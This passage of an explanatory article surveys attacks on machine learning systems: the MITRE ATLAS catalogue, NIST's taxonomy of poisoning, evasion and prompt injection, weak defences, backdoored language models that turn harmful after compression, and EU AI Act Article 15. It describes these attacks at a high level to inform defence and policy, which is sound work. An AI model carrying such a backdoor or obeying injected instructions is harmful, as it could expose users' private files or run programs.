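| Feasible | It worked in research | The turtle classified as a rifle |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system | Microsoft's attack on its own model |
| Realized | A real attacker used it in an incident | Poisoning through VirusTotal |

People use VirusTotal to share suspicious files and check them with many antivirus products. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. *VirusTotal Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry, describes how someone, still unidentified, had submitted many near-identical samples within a short time. Vassilev and colleagues report that the samples caused that family to be misclassified.

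In September 2025 the ATLAS catalogue had 33 case studies and 112 techniques, counting sub-techniques. By August 2026 it had 57 and 170, according to the training company EC-Council. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits more than 20 of the case studies and more than 45 of the techniques to a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, so the catalogue's growth does not mean that attacks increased at the same rate. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun writing code that lets companies test their own chatbots with prompt injection.

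### What the NIST taxonomy says about defences

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST, the American standards institute, gives security staff and machine learning researchers common names for attacks. Following it is voluntary. The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores its inputs, from generative AI.

| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks during training | Poisoned data, poisoned models | Poisoned data, poisoned models |
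| Attacks during use | Evasion, privacy attacks, inputs that waste computing time | Direct prompting (including jailbreaks), indirect prompt injection |

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself. A supplier can do this, and so can a participant in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. The server can try to reject harmful updates, but an attacker who knows how it checks them can design updates that pass.

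Vassilev and colleagues are pessimistic about defences. Widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. The taxonomy lists only three types of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to certify a network, but it handles only some network operations and scales poorly to large networks. All three defences reduce accuracy and require extra computing time.

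How well a developer can defend against poisoning depends on what the attacker wants. A developer will probably notice poison that makes a model worse at everything, because the model's test scores fall. Targeted poisoning is much harder to stop, and the taxonomy calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

There is also a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance at all of behaving in some unwanted way, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore cannot remove the risk. The result does not mean that an attacker could find the prompt in practice, and Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing models against attacks, because testing can make an attack require more effort than most attackers will make. They suggest that companies design applications assuming that some prompt injection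 attacks will succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions.

The taxonomy deliberately omits guidance on how much risk an organisation should accept. A company will learn from it what can go wrong and which defences are weak, but must still decide whether to use the model.

### What developers disclose about their data

A company that uses someone else's language model has little chance of checking it for poisoned training data. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few developers of large models publish key details about where their training data came from. Those that do publish them describe an enormous amount of text and images, from so many sources that usually no single organisation controls all of it.

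The taxonomy recommends cryptographic records of where data came from and whether it has changed. Such records, like the hashes that some image datasets now include, do not help if the data was poisoned before they were made.

Examining the finished model is a poor substitute, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer reads source code. Even a model that passes its tests may behave differently after a user compresses it to run on a phone or a cheaper computer. Researchers have built language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful when a user rounds the weights with a standard compression method.

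Some developers study poisoning openly. Anthropic, for instance, helped run the experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor using 250 documents. But customers can't learn from published research on an attack what data a particular commercial model was trained on or how the company screened that data.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must, where appropriate, take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article defines adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

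The rule covers stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It also covers AI in products that already have to meet European safety rules. A language model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, but Article 15 covers a system built on such a model if the system's use is high-risk.

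No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published on 24 July, the law firm Garrigues reported. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas.

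The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The law presumes that a company following an official standard has met the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

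Without a standard, it is hard to say what compliance would involve. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and says the Commission should encourage others to develop benchmarks. This wording could be read loosely enough to accept a company's word that it had tried, or strictly enough to require more than anyone can deliver, since even the best defended CIFAR-10 classifier fails on about a quarter of images under attack.

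Researchers call resistance to adversarial examples robustness, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity and also discusses robustness in connection with errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal and technical shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its terms with those of machine learning research.

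### Neglect or sensible priorities?

Companies with limited security budgets have to choose which threats to address, and there is a good case that many were right to put other threats ahead of attacks on models. The surveys and the delayed law therefore do not necessarily show that companies and governments ignored the warnings. One analyst, who thought attacks on models looked futuristic, told Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", meaning deceptive emails aimed at particular employees and malicious software on the company's computers.

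Records of real attacks mostly support the analyst. Attackers rarely compute gradients, and the cases that Vassilev and colleagues collected were simple. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to use masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people to fool its checks, including face recognition. One man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. When researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently, they found 100 adversarial examples, made by methods such as cropping and blurring.

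However, the researchers looked only at phishing pages the detector had marked as uncertain, so their figures would exclude better attacks that made the detector confident a page was safe.

Poisoning is also difficult because the attacker has to influence the training data, but it does happen. Besides the VirusTotal case, Vassilev and colleagues describe several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new data, so attackers could keep supplying misleading examples. A backdoor in a model would be much harder to notice, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

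Sensible priorities explain why a bank in 2020 did not worry much about adversarial examples. But many practitioners had never heard of attacks such as poisoning, so they could not have decided that phishing mattered more. Nor do priorities explain why security analysts assumed that a software library would protect them. Large companies and governments responded with ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the AI Act, but the interviews suggest that many smaller organisations didn't know about the problem.

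The case for waiting is also weaker for AI agents. Attacking an image classifier usually takes technical skill and a reason to want a wrong label, but someone may be able to attack an agent that reads email just by sending it a message. A successful attack can expose private files or run a program. Prompt injection thus resembles phishing, which companies already treat as their top security priority.

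Microsoft's history suggests that companies often change only after an attack does serious damage. Kumar and colleagues recall that after the Code Red worm hit its web servers in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security flaws. It then made security checks a regular part of writing software, and reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. The researchers wanted companies to add attacks on machine learning to the same checks before a similar incident forced them to.
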